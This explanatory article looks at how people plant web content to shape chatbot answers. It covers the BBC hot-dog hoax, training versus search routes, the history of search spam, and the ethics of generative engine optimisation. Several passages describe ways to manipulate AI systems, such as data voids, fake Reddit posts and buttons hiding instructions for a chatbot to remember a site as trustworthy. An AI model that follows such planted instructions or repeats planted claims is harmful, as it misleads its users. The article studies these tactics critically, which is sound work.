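# Planting web content to influence what language models learn and repeat

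## How text on the web reaches a language model

Planted content is text that someone publishes online to change the answers language models give. Language models are the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. They learn from vast collections of text, much of it from the web, and write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies and marketers plant content so that chatbots will recommend their products, and pranksters do it for amusement. Some researchers suspect that state-linked groups that publish propaganda in bulk also aim to change chatbots' answers. Planted content may be true or false, and its author may disclose or hide its purpose.

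Text on the web can get into a chatbot's answer in two ways. On the training route, a developer collects a page and a model learns from it before release. On the search route, a chatbot finds the page in a live web search while answering a question, and the model does not change. The same page can take both routes, and press reports often confuse them.

### The hot-dog experiment

In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a technology journalist at the BBC, spent 20 minutes writing a made-up article for his personal website about the best tech journalists at eating hot dogs. He ranked himself first, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist, and filled the other places with invented reporters and real ones who had given him permission. According to the account reproduced in Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), ChatGPT, the Gemini app and Google's AI Overviews (the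 AI-written answers above ordinary search results) were repeating the ranking within 24 hours, though Claude was not.

Germain said in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* that he got the idea from Lily Ray, a search-engine specialist who had told him companies were already doing this widely. He also posted a second made-up article, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping. When his interviewer searched Google for that topic during the recording, the AI Overview described Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, an officer Germain had invented, as directing traffic with hoops.

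Claude's better result is hard to interpret. According to Infobae's *Engañan a Gemini y ChatGPT para que den información falsa* (2026), its answers said it might be a joke and left out the details. Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything* leaves open the possibility that Claude was just slower to pick up the page.

The chatbots must have found Germain's page by searching the web, because no developer collects new text, trains a model on it and releases the result overnight. Germain gave the same explanation. GPT-5.2, OpenAI's flagship model that winter, had learned from data up to 31 August 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.2 ‘Garlic’ with 400K Context Window for Enterprise Coding*, and Germain wrote his article more than five months after that date. Bruce Schneier, the security expert who runs Schneier on Security, introduced the story by remarking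 that anyone can poison AI training data, or tamper with the text from which a model learns, by creating a website. The dates make that explanation very unlikely here. According to Landymore's *It’s Comically Easy to Trick ChatGPT Into Saying Things About People*, the trick works on questions that the training data cannot answer and that send the chatbot to the web.

### The training route

Training starts with a crawl. A crawler is a program that visits web pages, saves copies and follows their links to other pages. The large developers run their own crawlers, and many training sets also draw on Common Crawl, a free public archive that releases a new crawl roughly every month. Its crawl for February 2026, the month of the hot-dog experiment, ran from 6 to 19 February, captured 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts (roughly, separate websites) and went online on 22 February (Foppiano,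 Vaughan and Dalhuijsen, 2026, *February 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). About 626 million of the addresses were new to the archive, so a new page on an obscure site can be included. However, the crawl averaged only about 46 pages per host, so inclusion is not guaranteed.

A saved page consists mostly of code, menus and layout. The next step, text extraction, removes these and keeps the readable words, so a claim that appears only inside an image is lost. Common Crawl distributes both the raw captures and files that, according to Grounding Page's *Common Crawl Web Corpus*, contain only the extracted plain text. In the February crawl, the raw captures took up 79.5 tebibytes in compressed form and the text files just under 6.

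Developers then filter the text. They delete duplicate passages and use classifiers, smaller programs that sort pages by quality or subject, to decide what to keep. In its summary of how it built Claude Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic (2026) lists deduplication and classification among its methods. Gizmodo's suggestion that companies feed scraped text into their models without any vetting is therefore too strong, though the use of filters doesn't show how much planted text gets past them.

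Software next cuts the surviving text into tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A token is a short string of characters, often a whole common word or a fragment of a rarer one. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through trillions of tokens and at each position assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so as to reduce the loss

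L = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where xₜ is the token that actually came next and p is the probability that the model gave it, in view of the tokens before it. Suppose the text reads "the hot-dog champion among tech journalists is Thomas" and the next token is "Germain". If the model gave that token a probability of one in a thousand, the token adds about 6.9 to the loss (using natural logarithms); at a probability of one half it would add about 0.7. The adjustment pushes the probability up, usually by very little for a single passage. Repetition across many pages pushes it further.

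Pretraining on a page changes how likely the model is to produce certain words after others. It does not store the page as a file in the model, and it usually leaves no record of where a claim came from. A model that answers from its weights alone therefore cannot look up its source, though it may produce something that resembles one.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any text it is given but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding the responses that they or their grading systems prefer. Anthropic says it aims to make Sonnet 5.5 an effective assistant whose behaviour fits the values in its constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act. A claim learned in pretraining can remain in the model after post-training but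 seldom come up, for instance because the assistant has learned to decline the kind of question that would elicit it.

A model's knowledge cutoff is the last date its training data covers, and the model is released some months later. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* lists a cutoff of January 2026 for a model released on 9 June, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists a cutoff of June 2026 for one released on 1 September. A page published just before the cutoff would have taken between two and five months to affect anyone's answers. Cutoffs are also less sharp than a single date suggests. People keep writing about an event long after it happens, so the training data usually covers the final weeks before the cutoff less thoroughly than the year before.

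### The search route

On the search route, the system retrieves web text after a user asks a question and before it replies. Some products have search built in, such as the AI Overviews in Google's results. In others, the model can search when a question seems to need recent or specialised information, and users can often tell it to. A chatbot that answers from its weights without searching will not pick up a new page, however well the page's author has placed it.

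If the system does search, it turns the question into one or more queries and sends them to a search index, a database of pages that a crawler has already visited. It may also open a page while answering. OpenAI runs separate robots for these jobs: OAI-SearchBot gathers pages for ChatGPT's search results, ChatGPT-User visits a page when a user's request calls for it, and GPTBot collects text for training. Anthropic divides the work the same way. But the separation is partly a matter of permissions. If a site allows both GPTBot and OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes, so a page collected for search, such as the hot-dog page, could later enter a training set.

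The index then ranks the candidate pages, mostly by how well they match the query and how reputable they appear. Germain's website gets little traffic and would have ranked low on a subject with plenty of good coverage. But no other page covered hot-dog-eating journalists, a situation researchers call a data void. Google told the BBC, according to Infobae, that its systems keep 99 per cent of results free of spam. That average may well be right, but it gives little assurance about a query for which only one page exists.

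Retrieval means fetching outside documents and giving their text to a model. Google calls basing an answer on these documents "grounding." Search Engine Journal notes that a single setting, Google-Extended, lets site owners control whether their pages are used to train Gemini and to ground its answers, without affecting their place in Google Search. The system adds the retrieved passages to the prompt alongside the user's question, and the model writes its answer using both, usually with links. Retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so the page's text isn't available in the next conversation unless a search retrieves it again.

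A retrieved page can also contain hidden instructions for the model, such as a command to forward a user's private messages. This is prompt injection, which is a different problem from planted claims and needs different defences.

### Telling the routes apart

The easiest clue to check, when deciding whether a chatbot got a claim from search or from training, is how long ago the claim first appeared. A chatbot that repeats a claim within days of its first appearance anywhere has used search. A long delay is much weaker evidence of training, since search also returns old pages.

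The model's training cutoff gives a firmer test. A page that went online after the cutoff cannot have been in the training data, but an earlier page might have reached the model by either route. The hot-dog article now predates the cutoffs of some models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a cutoff of 30 April 2026, and Claude Fable 5.1's is in June, so both models may have learned about the championship in training, presumably along with the many articles exposing it. Anyone repeating the experiment on current models would need a new made-up story.

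Switching search off is the most direct way to test whether a model has learned a planted claim. Developers can usually call a model without giving it a search tool. Anthropic does something similar when it measures how often Claude makes up facts. It asks questions on 41 subjects, allows no online lookup, and marks each answer as right, wrong or declined. If a planted claim keeps coming back under these conditions, and the question does not give it away, the model has learned it. Answers that merely sound informed can mislead, however. Some time after the BBC story, Gizmodo asked ChatGPT about the best hot-dog-eating tech reporter and got a list of hypothetical champions headed by the journalist Kara Swisher. ChatGPT named Germain, linked to his page and dismissed the claim as fake only after Gizmodo pressed for real information. Most likely, ChatGPT improvised the first answer from its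 weights and ran a search before giving the second.

A link to the planted page is good but imperfect evidence of retrieval, because AI answers sometimes link to pages that lack the relevant information, as Germain told Scientific American. A missing link is very weak evidence against retrieval. In Germain's tests, Gemini gave no source while the other tools linked to his article, according to dev.ua's *BBC journalist hacks ChatGPT and Gemini in 20 minutes*. Yet Gemini had picked up the hot-dog claim within a day, far too fast for training. The tools that linked to him rarely mentioned that he was the only source on the subject.

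Germain also edited his article after some chatbots described it as a possible joke. He added the words "this is not satire", and for a while afterwards the chatbots appeared to take it more seriously. If answers change to match edits to a page, they must come from a recent copy of it. But chatbot replies vary from one attempt to the next, so a few queries before and after an edit can only suggest that the edit changed the answers.

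### How long an effect lasts

An effect that depends on search lasts only while the page stays in the index and ranks well for the question, so the author can end it by deleting the page, and the search company can end it by demoting the page. By the time Gizmodo checked, Google's AI Overview had stopped naming Germain and reported no prominent tech journalists known for competitive hot-dog eating. Gizmodo inferred that the companies had intervened, but a search by then would also have found news stories explaining the hoax, which could have corrected the answer without intervention. The hula-hooping police officers, who had drawn less publicity, were still turning up when Scientific American recorded its interview.

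Publicity can also entrench a claim. Katie Notopoulos, a reporter at Business Insider, published a rival article that ranked herself first, but the chatbot kept naming Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was mainly because his BBC story and several blog posts had repeated his claim, even while calling it false, which gave his page some weight in search.

Text that a model has learned stays in it for as long as the model is in use. Anthropic will not retire Claude Fable 5.1 before September 2027, at least 14 months after its cutoff, and older models can stay in use much longer. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* still lists one with a cutoff of August 2023. Deleting the original page does not change these models. A developer can train a model further so that it stops repeating a claim, or rely on search to supply a correction, but the only sure way to remove a document's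 influence is to train again without it. This persistence is also commercially attractive, and Common Crawl now offers search marketers a free guide to staying visible in "the crawl that trains" language models.

Deleting a page does not protect later models from it. Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots available permanently, so a developer who builds a new training set from them can pick up a page years after its author took it down. A site that blocks Anthropic's training crawler signals only that its future material should stay out of the training data.

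## Search-engine spam and what it has in common with planting text for models

People were publishing text for machines rather than readers long before chatbots existed. Web spam consists of pages or links made to deceive a search engine's ranking. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's *Web Spam Taxonomy* counts as spam any deliberate action meant to make a page look more relevant or important than it really is. Chatbots that search the web depend on the same kind of ranking, so the history of web spam is a useful guide to how people plant text for them to find. It is a much poorer guide to planting text in training data, because training has no ranking to deceive.

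### Words, then links

Early search engines ranked pages mainly by the words on them. A common measure, TF-IDF, multiplies how often a term occurs on a page by how rare it is across the collection. In one of Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's examples, "apple" makes up 6 of a page's 30 words and appears in 4 of 40 documents, so the page scores 6/30 × 40/4 = 2. Authors can raise this score by repeating a word, even though they can't control how rare it is elsewhere. Spammers stuffed pages with their target keywords, often in white text on a white background so that visitors wouldn't notice. Some pasted in entire dictionaries to match as many queries as possible. By May 1996 the press was calling this "spamdexing".

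Search engines responded by giving little or no weight to the keyword lists that authors put in a page's hidden header, and by looking for evidence from other people, which links seemed to provide. Page, Brin and colleagues (1998), in *The PageRank Citation Ranking*, described the method behind Google's early results. It treats a link as a recommendation and gives more weight to links from important pages. They also warned that a simple program can create huge numbers of pages, and that any method that counts features people can copy is "prone to manipulation".

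PageRank imagines a surfer who follows a random link from each page with probability c, called the damping factor, and otherwise jumps to a random page anywhere on the web. A page's score is roughly the share of time the surfer spends on it:

p(i) = (1 − c)/N + c Σ p(j)/out(j)

Here N is the number of pages on the web, the sum runs over every page j that links to page i, and out(j) is the number of links on page j. Each page therefore divides the score it passes on equally among the pages it links to. According to *PageRank as a Function of the Damping Factor*, by Boldi, Santini and Vigna, Brin and Page originally suggested a damping factor of 0.85, and most people kept using it.

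### What a link farm is worth

A link farm is a group of pages that exist to raise the score of a target page. The formula shows how much it can achieve. A page with no incoming links gets only the first term, 0.15/N. Call this minimum m. Suppose a spammer sets up 100 pages that nobody else links to, each with a single link to the target. Each page has a score of m and passes on 0.85m, so the target scores

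m + 100 × 0.85m = 86m.

The spammer can do better by linking the target back to the 100 pages. If the target's score is s, it passes 0.0085s to each of them, and each passes 85 per cent of its new total back to the target:

s = m + 100 × 0.85 × (m + 0.0085s) = 86m + 0.7225s.

Solving this gives s = 86m/0.2775, or about 310m. The return links more than triple the score because a surfer who reaches the target now usually stays inside the farm. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina proved in *Link Spam Alliances* (2005) that no other arrangement of the same pages gives the target a higher score. With links only from the spammer, the target scores at least 46 times as much as the average page on the web.

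Spammers could gain still more by cooperating. If two spammers with farms of this size removed the links back to their supporting pages and linked their targets only to each other, each target's score would satisfy s = 86m + 0.85s, which gives about 573m. In larger alliances, whether every member gained could depend on how the targets were linked. In Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina's example of ten farms with between 1,000 and 10,000 pages each, all ten gained if every target linked to every other, but if the targets linked in a ring, the largest farm would have done better alone.

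Search engines combined PageRank with other signals, so a high PageRank did not guarantee a high position, but spammers evidently still wanted one. *Web Spam Taxonomy* cites three samples, from crawls in 2002 and 2003, that researchers checked by hand. Spam made up 6.9 and 8.1 per cent of pages in two of them and 18 per cent of sites in the third. Researchers in the third study sorted the sites in AltaVista's index into 20 bands by PageRank, and almost a fifth of the sampled sites in the second-highest band were spam.

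Link farms also left traces because programs generated most of the large ones, giving thousands of pages exactly the same number of links, which is rare on the ordinary web. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina instead recalculated PageRank so that the surfer's random jumps landed only on sites known to be good, then looked for pages whose scores fell sharply. This flagged about 25,000 of the 31 million sites in AltaVista's index, and around 95 per cent of those were the targets of very large farms. The more skilled spammers built irregular farms, which were harder to find.

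### Borrowing other people's sites

Building a link farm costs money, and one link from an established site can be worth as much as many farm pages. Spammers therefore posted links in blog comments and guest books. They also bought expired domains that other sites still linked to. In January 2005 Google, Yahoo and Microsoft introduced the "nofollow" tag, which let blogs tell search engines to give commenters' links no credit.

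Google bombs exploited the wording of links rather than their number. Search engines treat a link's clickable text as a description of the page it leads to, and give it more weight than ordinary text. In 2001 the blogger Adam Mathes used this to make a friend's website the top result for "talentless hack". From late 2003 a search for "miserable failure" led to the White House biography of George W. Bush, which did not contain the phrase. Google changed its algorithm in January 2007 so that such searches mostly brought up discussions of the prank. Coverage of the hot-dog hoax may have had a similar effect.

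Content farms had less need to deceive. They worked out which questions people were typing into search engines and paid freelancers small sums to answer them quickly. Demand Media, the best known, was producing thousands of articles and videos a day by 2009. The pages were real and on topic but often contained little information. Google's Panda update, in February 2011, lowered the ranking of sites with a lot of thin or copied material and noticeably changed the results of about 12 per cent of searches in the United States. The Penguin update, in April 2012, targeted link schemes and keyword stuffing and affected about 3 per cent of searches in English. At first, a site that Penguin had demoted could not recover until Google next ran the update, sometimes more than a year later. Since September 2016, Penguin has run continuously, and it mostly ignores bad links instead of demoting the whole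 site.

As it became harder to build a reputation artificially, marketers began paying to use another site's. A newspaper or university would host a company's coupons or product reviews, which then ranked well because of the host's reputation. Google announced a policy against this "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and began enforcing it that May. In November 2024 it extended the policy to cases where the host was partly involved in producing the pages.

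This last tactic carries over most directly to chatbots, since AI search systems also favour established sites. Chen, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *Unveiling the Resilience of LLM-Enhanced Search Engines against Black-Hat SEO Manipulation* that the share of links to authoritative domains was nearly 50 per cent higher in ChatGPT's results than in Google's. This preference helps keep out obscure spam sites, but it makes a page on a trusted site more useful to anyone who can get one published.

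### Contests for meaningless phrases

Search-engine optimisation (SEO) means getting pages to rank well in search results, by legitimate or deceptive means. Its practitioners sometimes compete to rank first for a phrase that nobody would otherwise search for. German webmasters held the first recorded contest in November 2002, using "Schnitzelmitkartoffelsalat", which is "schnitzel with potato salad" written as one word. The best-known contest in English began in May 2004 and used "nigritude ultramarine", a roundabout way of saying "dark blue", after its sponsor, the advertising company DarkBlue.com. Google had no results for the phrase when the contest was announced.

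At that point anyone could have taken first place with a single page. Gyöngyi and Garcia-Molina explain in their discussion of dictionary dumping that so few pages are relevant to an obscure term that even one with a poor score will appear among the top results. The spammer benefits from this lack of competition, not from the high weight TF-IDF gives a rare term, since that weight applies equally to every page that contains the term.

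First place became much harder to hold once other contestants joined, many of whom built networks of linked pages and left comments on other people's sites. The winner after two months was Anil Dash, a popular blogger who had written one post and asked readers to link to it. Ranking was easy when nobody else was competing, but reputation decided who kept first place. Germain's hot-dog page stayed ahead of its later rival in much the same way.

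In 2005 the German computer magazine *c't* ran a contest to rank highest in searches for "Hommingberger Gepardenforelle" (roughly "Hommingberg cheetah trout"), an invented fish. Contestants filled their pages with made-up facts about it, and search engines ranked these pages like any others. A list of links with names like that probably fooled few people, but a chatbot that condensed the same pages into a paragraph about the fish's habitat could be more convincing.

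### Old spam against AI search

Chen and colleagues tested whether classical black-hat SEO, meaning techniques that break search engines' rules, still works when a language model reads the results. They searched Google for 11,800 terms and saved the top 50 results for each. About a fifth of the terms concerned illegal goods or content and the others were trending searches. Using classifiers, they identified 1,602 cases in which a spam page had ranked for a query, and kept 1,000 of them, 200 for each of five techniques:

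- keyword stuffing;
- link farms;
- cloaking, which shows a search engine's crawler a different page from the one visitors get;
- redirection, often through a weakness in a reputable site;
- semantic confusion, which mixes illicit advertising into copied legitimate text.

The researchers sent each query three times to each of nine AI search systems, for a total of 27,000 requests. The systems included ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and five open-source projects. They counted an attack as successful if the final answer linked to the spam page.

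Very few spam pages made it into the systems' final references. On average, the systems answered 15.7 per cent of the queries without searching. When they searched, the spam page was missing from the retrieved results 98.2 per cent of the time. When it was present, the model left it out of its final references 85.2 per cent of the time. About 0.22 per cent of attacks (0.843 × 0.018 × 0.148) therefore got past all three stages, for an overall blocking rate of 99.78 per cent. Keyword stuffing never succeeded. Semantic confusion worked best, especially against Komo, a small AI search service, whose figures for each stage imply that about 4.5 per cent of those attacks got through.

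The result is reassuring about old spam, but several features of the test make it less so about planted content. ChatGPT let no spam through, partly because it did not search for 75.8 per cent of the queries. It refused about three in ten of those on safety grounds and wrongly treated the rest as statements that needed no search. ChatGPT did search when asked about the best hot-dog eaters in journalism, a question that would not trigger a safety refusal.

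The choice of pages also favours the AI systems. Every page in the test was chosen because it already ranked in Google for one exact query. Another conventional search engine, or Google with slightly different wording, would probably have missed many of them too. AI search systems usually rewrite a user's question before searching, and when Chen and colleagues put the rewritten queries into Google, 98.16 per cent no longer brought up the spam page. Much of the protection therefore came from changing the query so that it no longer matched the page, which did not require the system to recognise spam. A page that is the only one on its subject can still be found after the query has been reworded considerably.

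The test also counted only links, so a model that repeated a statement from a page without citing the page would have counted as a successful defence. The ChatGPT and Gemini tests used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5, which are several generations behind current systems.

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues tested pages designed for AI search. They built 450 sites promoting invented brands of the same type of product: 50 plain sites, 50 that used semantic confusion and 50 for each of seven newer techniques. They then asked nine AI systems to recommend products from these sites only. ChatGPT and Gemini would not open the pages. At the retrieval stage, semantic confusion did worse than the plain pages on six of the other seven systems and no better on the seventh. Pages with shorter paragraphs took the largest share of retrieved results on five of the seven, including 65 per cent on GPT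 Researcher.

*When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* (Li, Shao and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as evidence that manipulation aimed at the model succeeds where classical spam is filtered out. That claim goes further than the experiment supports, because the test sites competed only with one another. The results show which style of page the systems favored, but not how often such a page would beat genuine ones in an open search. Ordinary ranking still matters a great deal. In the *C-SEO Bench* tests, traditional SEO that moved a page higher among the model's sources worked better than most rewriting aimed at the model.

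### Where the comparison fails

Planting a page for a chatbot to find through search is much like spamming a search engine. In both cases the page has to get into an index and outrank its competitors, and the search company can demote it. The main difference is that search results show several links side by side, so the user can skip one that looks dubious, whereas a chatbot chooses among the sources itself and rewrites them in its own even tone.

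Cheating is also harder to define for language models than for search engines. Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) point out in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* that language models tend to favour text that closely matches the user's question. A shop that claims to sell "the best and cheapest smartphones" may therefore win a recommendation whether or not the claim is true. In traditional SEO, matching a page to likely searches is considered good practice. To penalise the shop, a search company might have to judge whether the claim is true, which it rarely had to do to catch a link farm.

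The comparison fails more seriously for training. Search spammers compete for a few visible places, since few users ever see a page ranked fortieth. But a model learns from the text of any page in its training set, however poorly that page would rank in search. Links help a crawler find the page, but a link farm that multiplies its PageRank by 310 does not make the model learn 310 times as much from it. Repeating the claim on many differently worded pages is more likely to influence the model, though most of those pages would be redundant for a search engine.

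Search-engine spammers can learn by trial and error, changing a page, checking its ranking a few days later and trying again. Someone who plants text for training has to wait for a new model and then work out whether the page made any difference, perhaps among thousands of others on the same subject. This makes it hard to influence training with any precision. It also means a developer may not discover a successful attempt until the model has been in use for months.

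Search engines can also penalize a site directly once they discover spam. In February 2011, Google manually demoted J. C. Penney's pages after a newspaper investigated paid links to the retailer. For one luggage search, the company fell from first place to seventy-first in about two hours. No developer can similarly demote a claim that a model has already learned. To keep the claim out of the next model, the developer must first work out which site was responsible.

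| | Ranking spam | Planted content: search route | Planted content: training route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | A page's position in a list of results | The sources a chatbot retrieves and what it writes from them | The patterns a model learns from its training text |
| Speed of feedback | Usually days or weeks | Sometimes less than a day | Months, after the release of a new model |
| What the user sees | A link among several others | A written answer, usually with links | An answer with no reliable trace of its source |
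| Who can penalise it | The search company | The search company, or a developer that blocks the source | The developer, by excluding the site from later training sets |
| Can it be reversed? | Yes, by demoting or removing the page | Yes, once searches stop returning the page | Only partly in a released model; fully by training again without the text |

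## Where optimisation ends and manipulation begins

Generative engine optimisation (GEO) means changing or publishing web content so that AI-written answers mention or cite it more. A research paper named the practice in November 2023, though many marketers call it answer engine optimisation (AEO). *Explaining GEO* (Rijo, 2026) describes the goal as getting AI systems to retrieve, cite or name the content. That description covers both a company that updates its own help pages and one that pays strangers to praise it on a forum. Many people would object to the paid praise but few to the updated help pages, and much of the trade falls between these two cases.

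### What GEO firms sell

The buyers range from multinationals to makers of hot tubs. Evertune, a start-up founded in April 2024, had more than 200 clients by early 2026, and drug companies, carmakers and luxury brands were among the first to use its tools, according to Deccan Herald. Many clients of First Page Sage, an older search agency, are obscure mid-sized firms competing with similar ones. Its chief executive, Evan Bailyn, described the business to a Wall Street Journal columnist, whose article Mint republished.

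As their basic product, generative engine optimisation (GEO) firms repeatedly put questions to several chatbots and report how often the answers name the client and which pages they cite. Evertune's clients ask a million questions a month on average. Most firms also offer writing. *Generative Engine Optimization Creates Underexamined Risks* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines the websites and blogs of four GEO companies and finds that they use language models to produce text answering many likely versions of a customer's question. The companies publish this text on the client's site and on outside platforms, then check the chatbots again.

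The most contentious service is placing claims about a client on other people's sites. Bailyn's firm puts a "brand authority statement" on at least ten websites, most of them owned by its other clients. One example is a claim that a hot tub is the highest-rated for sciatica. A chatbot that finds the statement on several of these sites may treat each one as an independent endorsement.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GEOHunter*, mapped a much larger placement business on three Chinese content platforms. They traced 466,357 promotional articles to 1,985 accounts, although they had to infer that nearly all the articles were paid for. Of the articles for lesser-known brands, 96 per cent promoted ordinary goods and services, including bicycles, liver tablets and exam courses, whereas earlier studies of Chinese search spam had found mostly gambling, counterfeits and other illicit trade. The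 accounts posed as news outlets or experts, but the median account on Bilibili, where the study began, had nine followers, so the articles evidently weren't written for subscribers.

### Why marketers target lists and Reddit

Il Post's *Influenzare le risposte dei chatbot può essere semplice* (2026) cites an estimate by Ahrefs, a search-marketing firm, that "best of" lists make up 44 per cent of the pages AI answers cite. Chatbots may cite them so often because a ranked list already has the form of an answer. The share must depend heavily on the questions asked, but it explains why companies publish so many lists. According to a count by The Atlantic that Il Post repeats, Shopify, which sells software for online shops, had published at least 60 lists ranking itself first, the design company Figma at least six, and ClickUp, which makes project-management software, nearly 300.

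Reddit appeals to marketers because people go there for other customers' opinions. It has also licensed its content to OpenAI and Google, according to Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025). Some companies, including Sonos, Spotify and General Motors, have openly answered customers or corrected mistakes on the site.

In late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit community about supplements and experimental drugs, said they would ban new posts about hormone replacement therapy and peptides, which are chains of amino acids that people take to build muscle or slow ageing. They accused companies selling these products of secretly posting in the community so that chatbots would pick up the posts. One moderator feared that someone would buy an unsafe product and get hurt. The moderators now limit both subjects to weekly threads. *Companies Are Using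 Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search* (Koebler, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, is the original report.

The moderators had good reason to be suspicious. Koebler found that GEO firms routinely use bots, fake accounts and paid human posters on Reddit, and that one of them, RedRover, advertises "an army of agents" to write posts. But it is hard to tell who is behind a given post. A moderator quoted in PYMNTS's *Fake Reddit Posts Are Hijacking What AI Tells You* said that you "just sort of know what to look for", and worried about punishing innocent people.

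Reddit's importance to chatbots is also less certain than the sales pitches suggest. A marketing agency told Deccan Herald that more than half of ChatGPT's answers to one class of product question cited Reddit. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that Reddit averaged 3.83 per cent of all links in ChatGPT's search answers in late July and early August 2026. An answer can contain many links, so both figures could be right. Reddit's share of links then fell to 0.52 per cent in mid-August. Promptwatch, which collected the link data, thinks ChatGPT probably changed how it selects sources but has not ruled out a fault in its own data.

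### The marketers' case and the critics' answer

Marketers argue that chatbots often give wrong information, or none, about real companies, and that correcting this helps users too. Athenahealth, an American health-care software company, is one of their better examples. In late 2024 its marketing chief, Stacy Simpson, asked several chatbots about the company. They lacked information about some of its products, failed to suggest it as an option, and took details from specialist websites that were years out of date. Athenahealth cleaned up its old pages and spent six months publishing 250,000 words aimed at "educating" the chatbots. Simpson says relevant answers now cite the company more often, though chatbots changed a good deal over the same period. If the new material is accurate, people choosing medical software probably get better answers.

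Seer Interactive's *Using GEO to Address Brand Misconceptions* argues more generally that AI answers can easily amplify outdated or inaccurate information about a brand that does not manage its presence online. Mitch Stoller, who runs an agency in the field, told Deccan Herald that chatbots favour clear, thorough and very detailed text, so companies have to offer substance.

There is evidence that language models leave things out as well as get them wrong. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, describes a test involving 112 start-ups. ChatGPT recognised 99.4 per cent of their products when given the name, but mentioned them in response to only 3.32 per cent of general questions like those a customer might ask.

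This second complaint is much weaker than the first. Correcting a false statement makes an answer more accurate, but adding a company to a recommendation list may only make the answer more favourable to that company. Any short list leaves out most of 112 start-ups, and users are worse off only if the ones left out were better than the ones included.

Companies can also be too quick to assume that an unwelcome answer is wrong. Seer Interactive's *GEO Experiment* found chatbots repeating a complaint from a single bad review about high turnover among the agency's account managers. The author admits having had no figures to show whether the complaint was true. One of Bailyn's clients wanted ChatGPT to say that it was not based in China. Bailyn said he could not do this because major news outlets had already covered the company's origins.

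Critics object to hidden influence even when the claims are true. Schneier on Security's *The Rise of Large-Language-Model Optimization* (2024) described an industry that manipulates AI-generated material for its clients. In an example from Wen and colleagues, a user asks ChatGPT for the best office chair and expects neutral advice, but a retailer has paid a GEO firm to get its chair into the answer. Unlike a sponsored search result, the recommendation has no label. Wen and colleagues expect companies that hide their motives to do better than those that pay for labelled advertising.

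Chatbots usually link to their sources, so users can check them. Wen and colleagues point out that the links show only what the system selected and not what it passed over, but few people look far down a page of search results either. Their point about labels is stronger, because a user who follows the link may find an article that gives no hint of who paid for it. Better filters for false information would not solve this, since much commercial optimisation uses accurate text.

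Martinez warns that strict filters against promotion could penalise small publishers that honestly describe their own products. Permissive filters, though, favour whoever can produce the most text.

### Two ways to draw the line

Martinez starts from the observation that honest and dishonest optimisers want the same thing. Let d be a page, T a change to it, Y the answer a chatbot writes when the page is available, and m a measure of visibility, such as whether the answer cites the page. Both kinds of optimiser look for a change that makes the average gain,

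τ = E[m(Y(T(d))) − m(Y(d))],

as large as possible. They differ in which changes they are willing to make. Martinez proposes four tests and requires a legitimate change to pass all of them:

- **Meaning preserved:** the facts and their qualifications remain true.
- **Evidence authentic:** readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- **No hidden instructions:** the document informs the user and does not contain covert commands to the model.
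- **Commercial intent disclosed:** the page is open about its commercial purpose and does not invent faults in competitors.

Reordering paragraphs or adding a verified source will normally pass. A made-up testimonial fails the second test. Some "summarise with AI" buttons on websites fail the third because, according to Il Post, they contained hidden instructions for the user's chatbot to remember the site as a trustworthy source.

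A well-written page can still be manipulative. *Counter-GEO-Bench* (2026) tests defences against misinformation in fluent, well-structured pages that use ordinary generative engine optimisation (GEO) techniques, and *GEO-Flag* (2026) warns that these techniques can make weak or false claims look well supported.

The rival view is that optimisation and manipulation differ only in intent. The terms researchers use often suggest this. *SAGEO Arena* (2026), for example, divides the field into "black-hat" work, which injects malicious content, and "white-hat" work, which modifies content cooperatively. Wen and colleagues come close to this view. They think benign and malicious actors pursue the same objective, but malicious ones disregard the truth or the quality of the product.

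Intent matters when deciding whom to blame, but it is a poor way to classify pages because outsiders can't observe it and the people involved may have different intentions. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot determine intent from their data, and that a brand may have paid for distribution without knowing how its agency would carry it out. In Agenda Digitale's *Ecco la nuova pubblicità occulta*, Elis Bonini, an AI strategist at a marketing agency, says many companies do not really know what they are buying. An outsider can check a statistic or look for hidden text without knowing what anyone intended. Disclosure is harder to check, since a post by an employee who hides their job can look exactly like a customer's.

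### Six hard cases

| Case | Meaning preserved | Evidence authentic | No hidden instructions | Commercial intent disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate product FAQ written for machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Self-ranking list that is open about its author | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | On the page, but perhaps not in the answer |
| True posts by undisclosed employees | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
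| Real product with invented statistics | No | No | Yes | Varies |
| Invented product published as an experiment | No | No | Yes | No commercial intent |
| Stories of well-behaved AI | Fiction | Fiction | Unclear | No commercial intent |

**An accurate product FAQ** passes the tests easily. Carmakers that publish whole owner's manuals for chatbots to find are giving drivers useful information, even though few people will read the manuals themselves. But the first test compares a document with an earlier version, and a new FAQ has none. It could be accurate in every sentence and still leave out a safety recall. The tests also apply to only one document at a time. One luxury fashion brand went from publishing five items a month to about 100. If each item is accurate and signed, the tests set no limit on the number, so they leave open whether a company may crowd out its competitors by volume.

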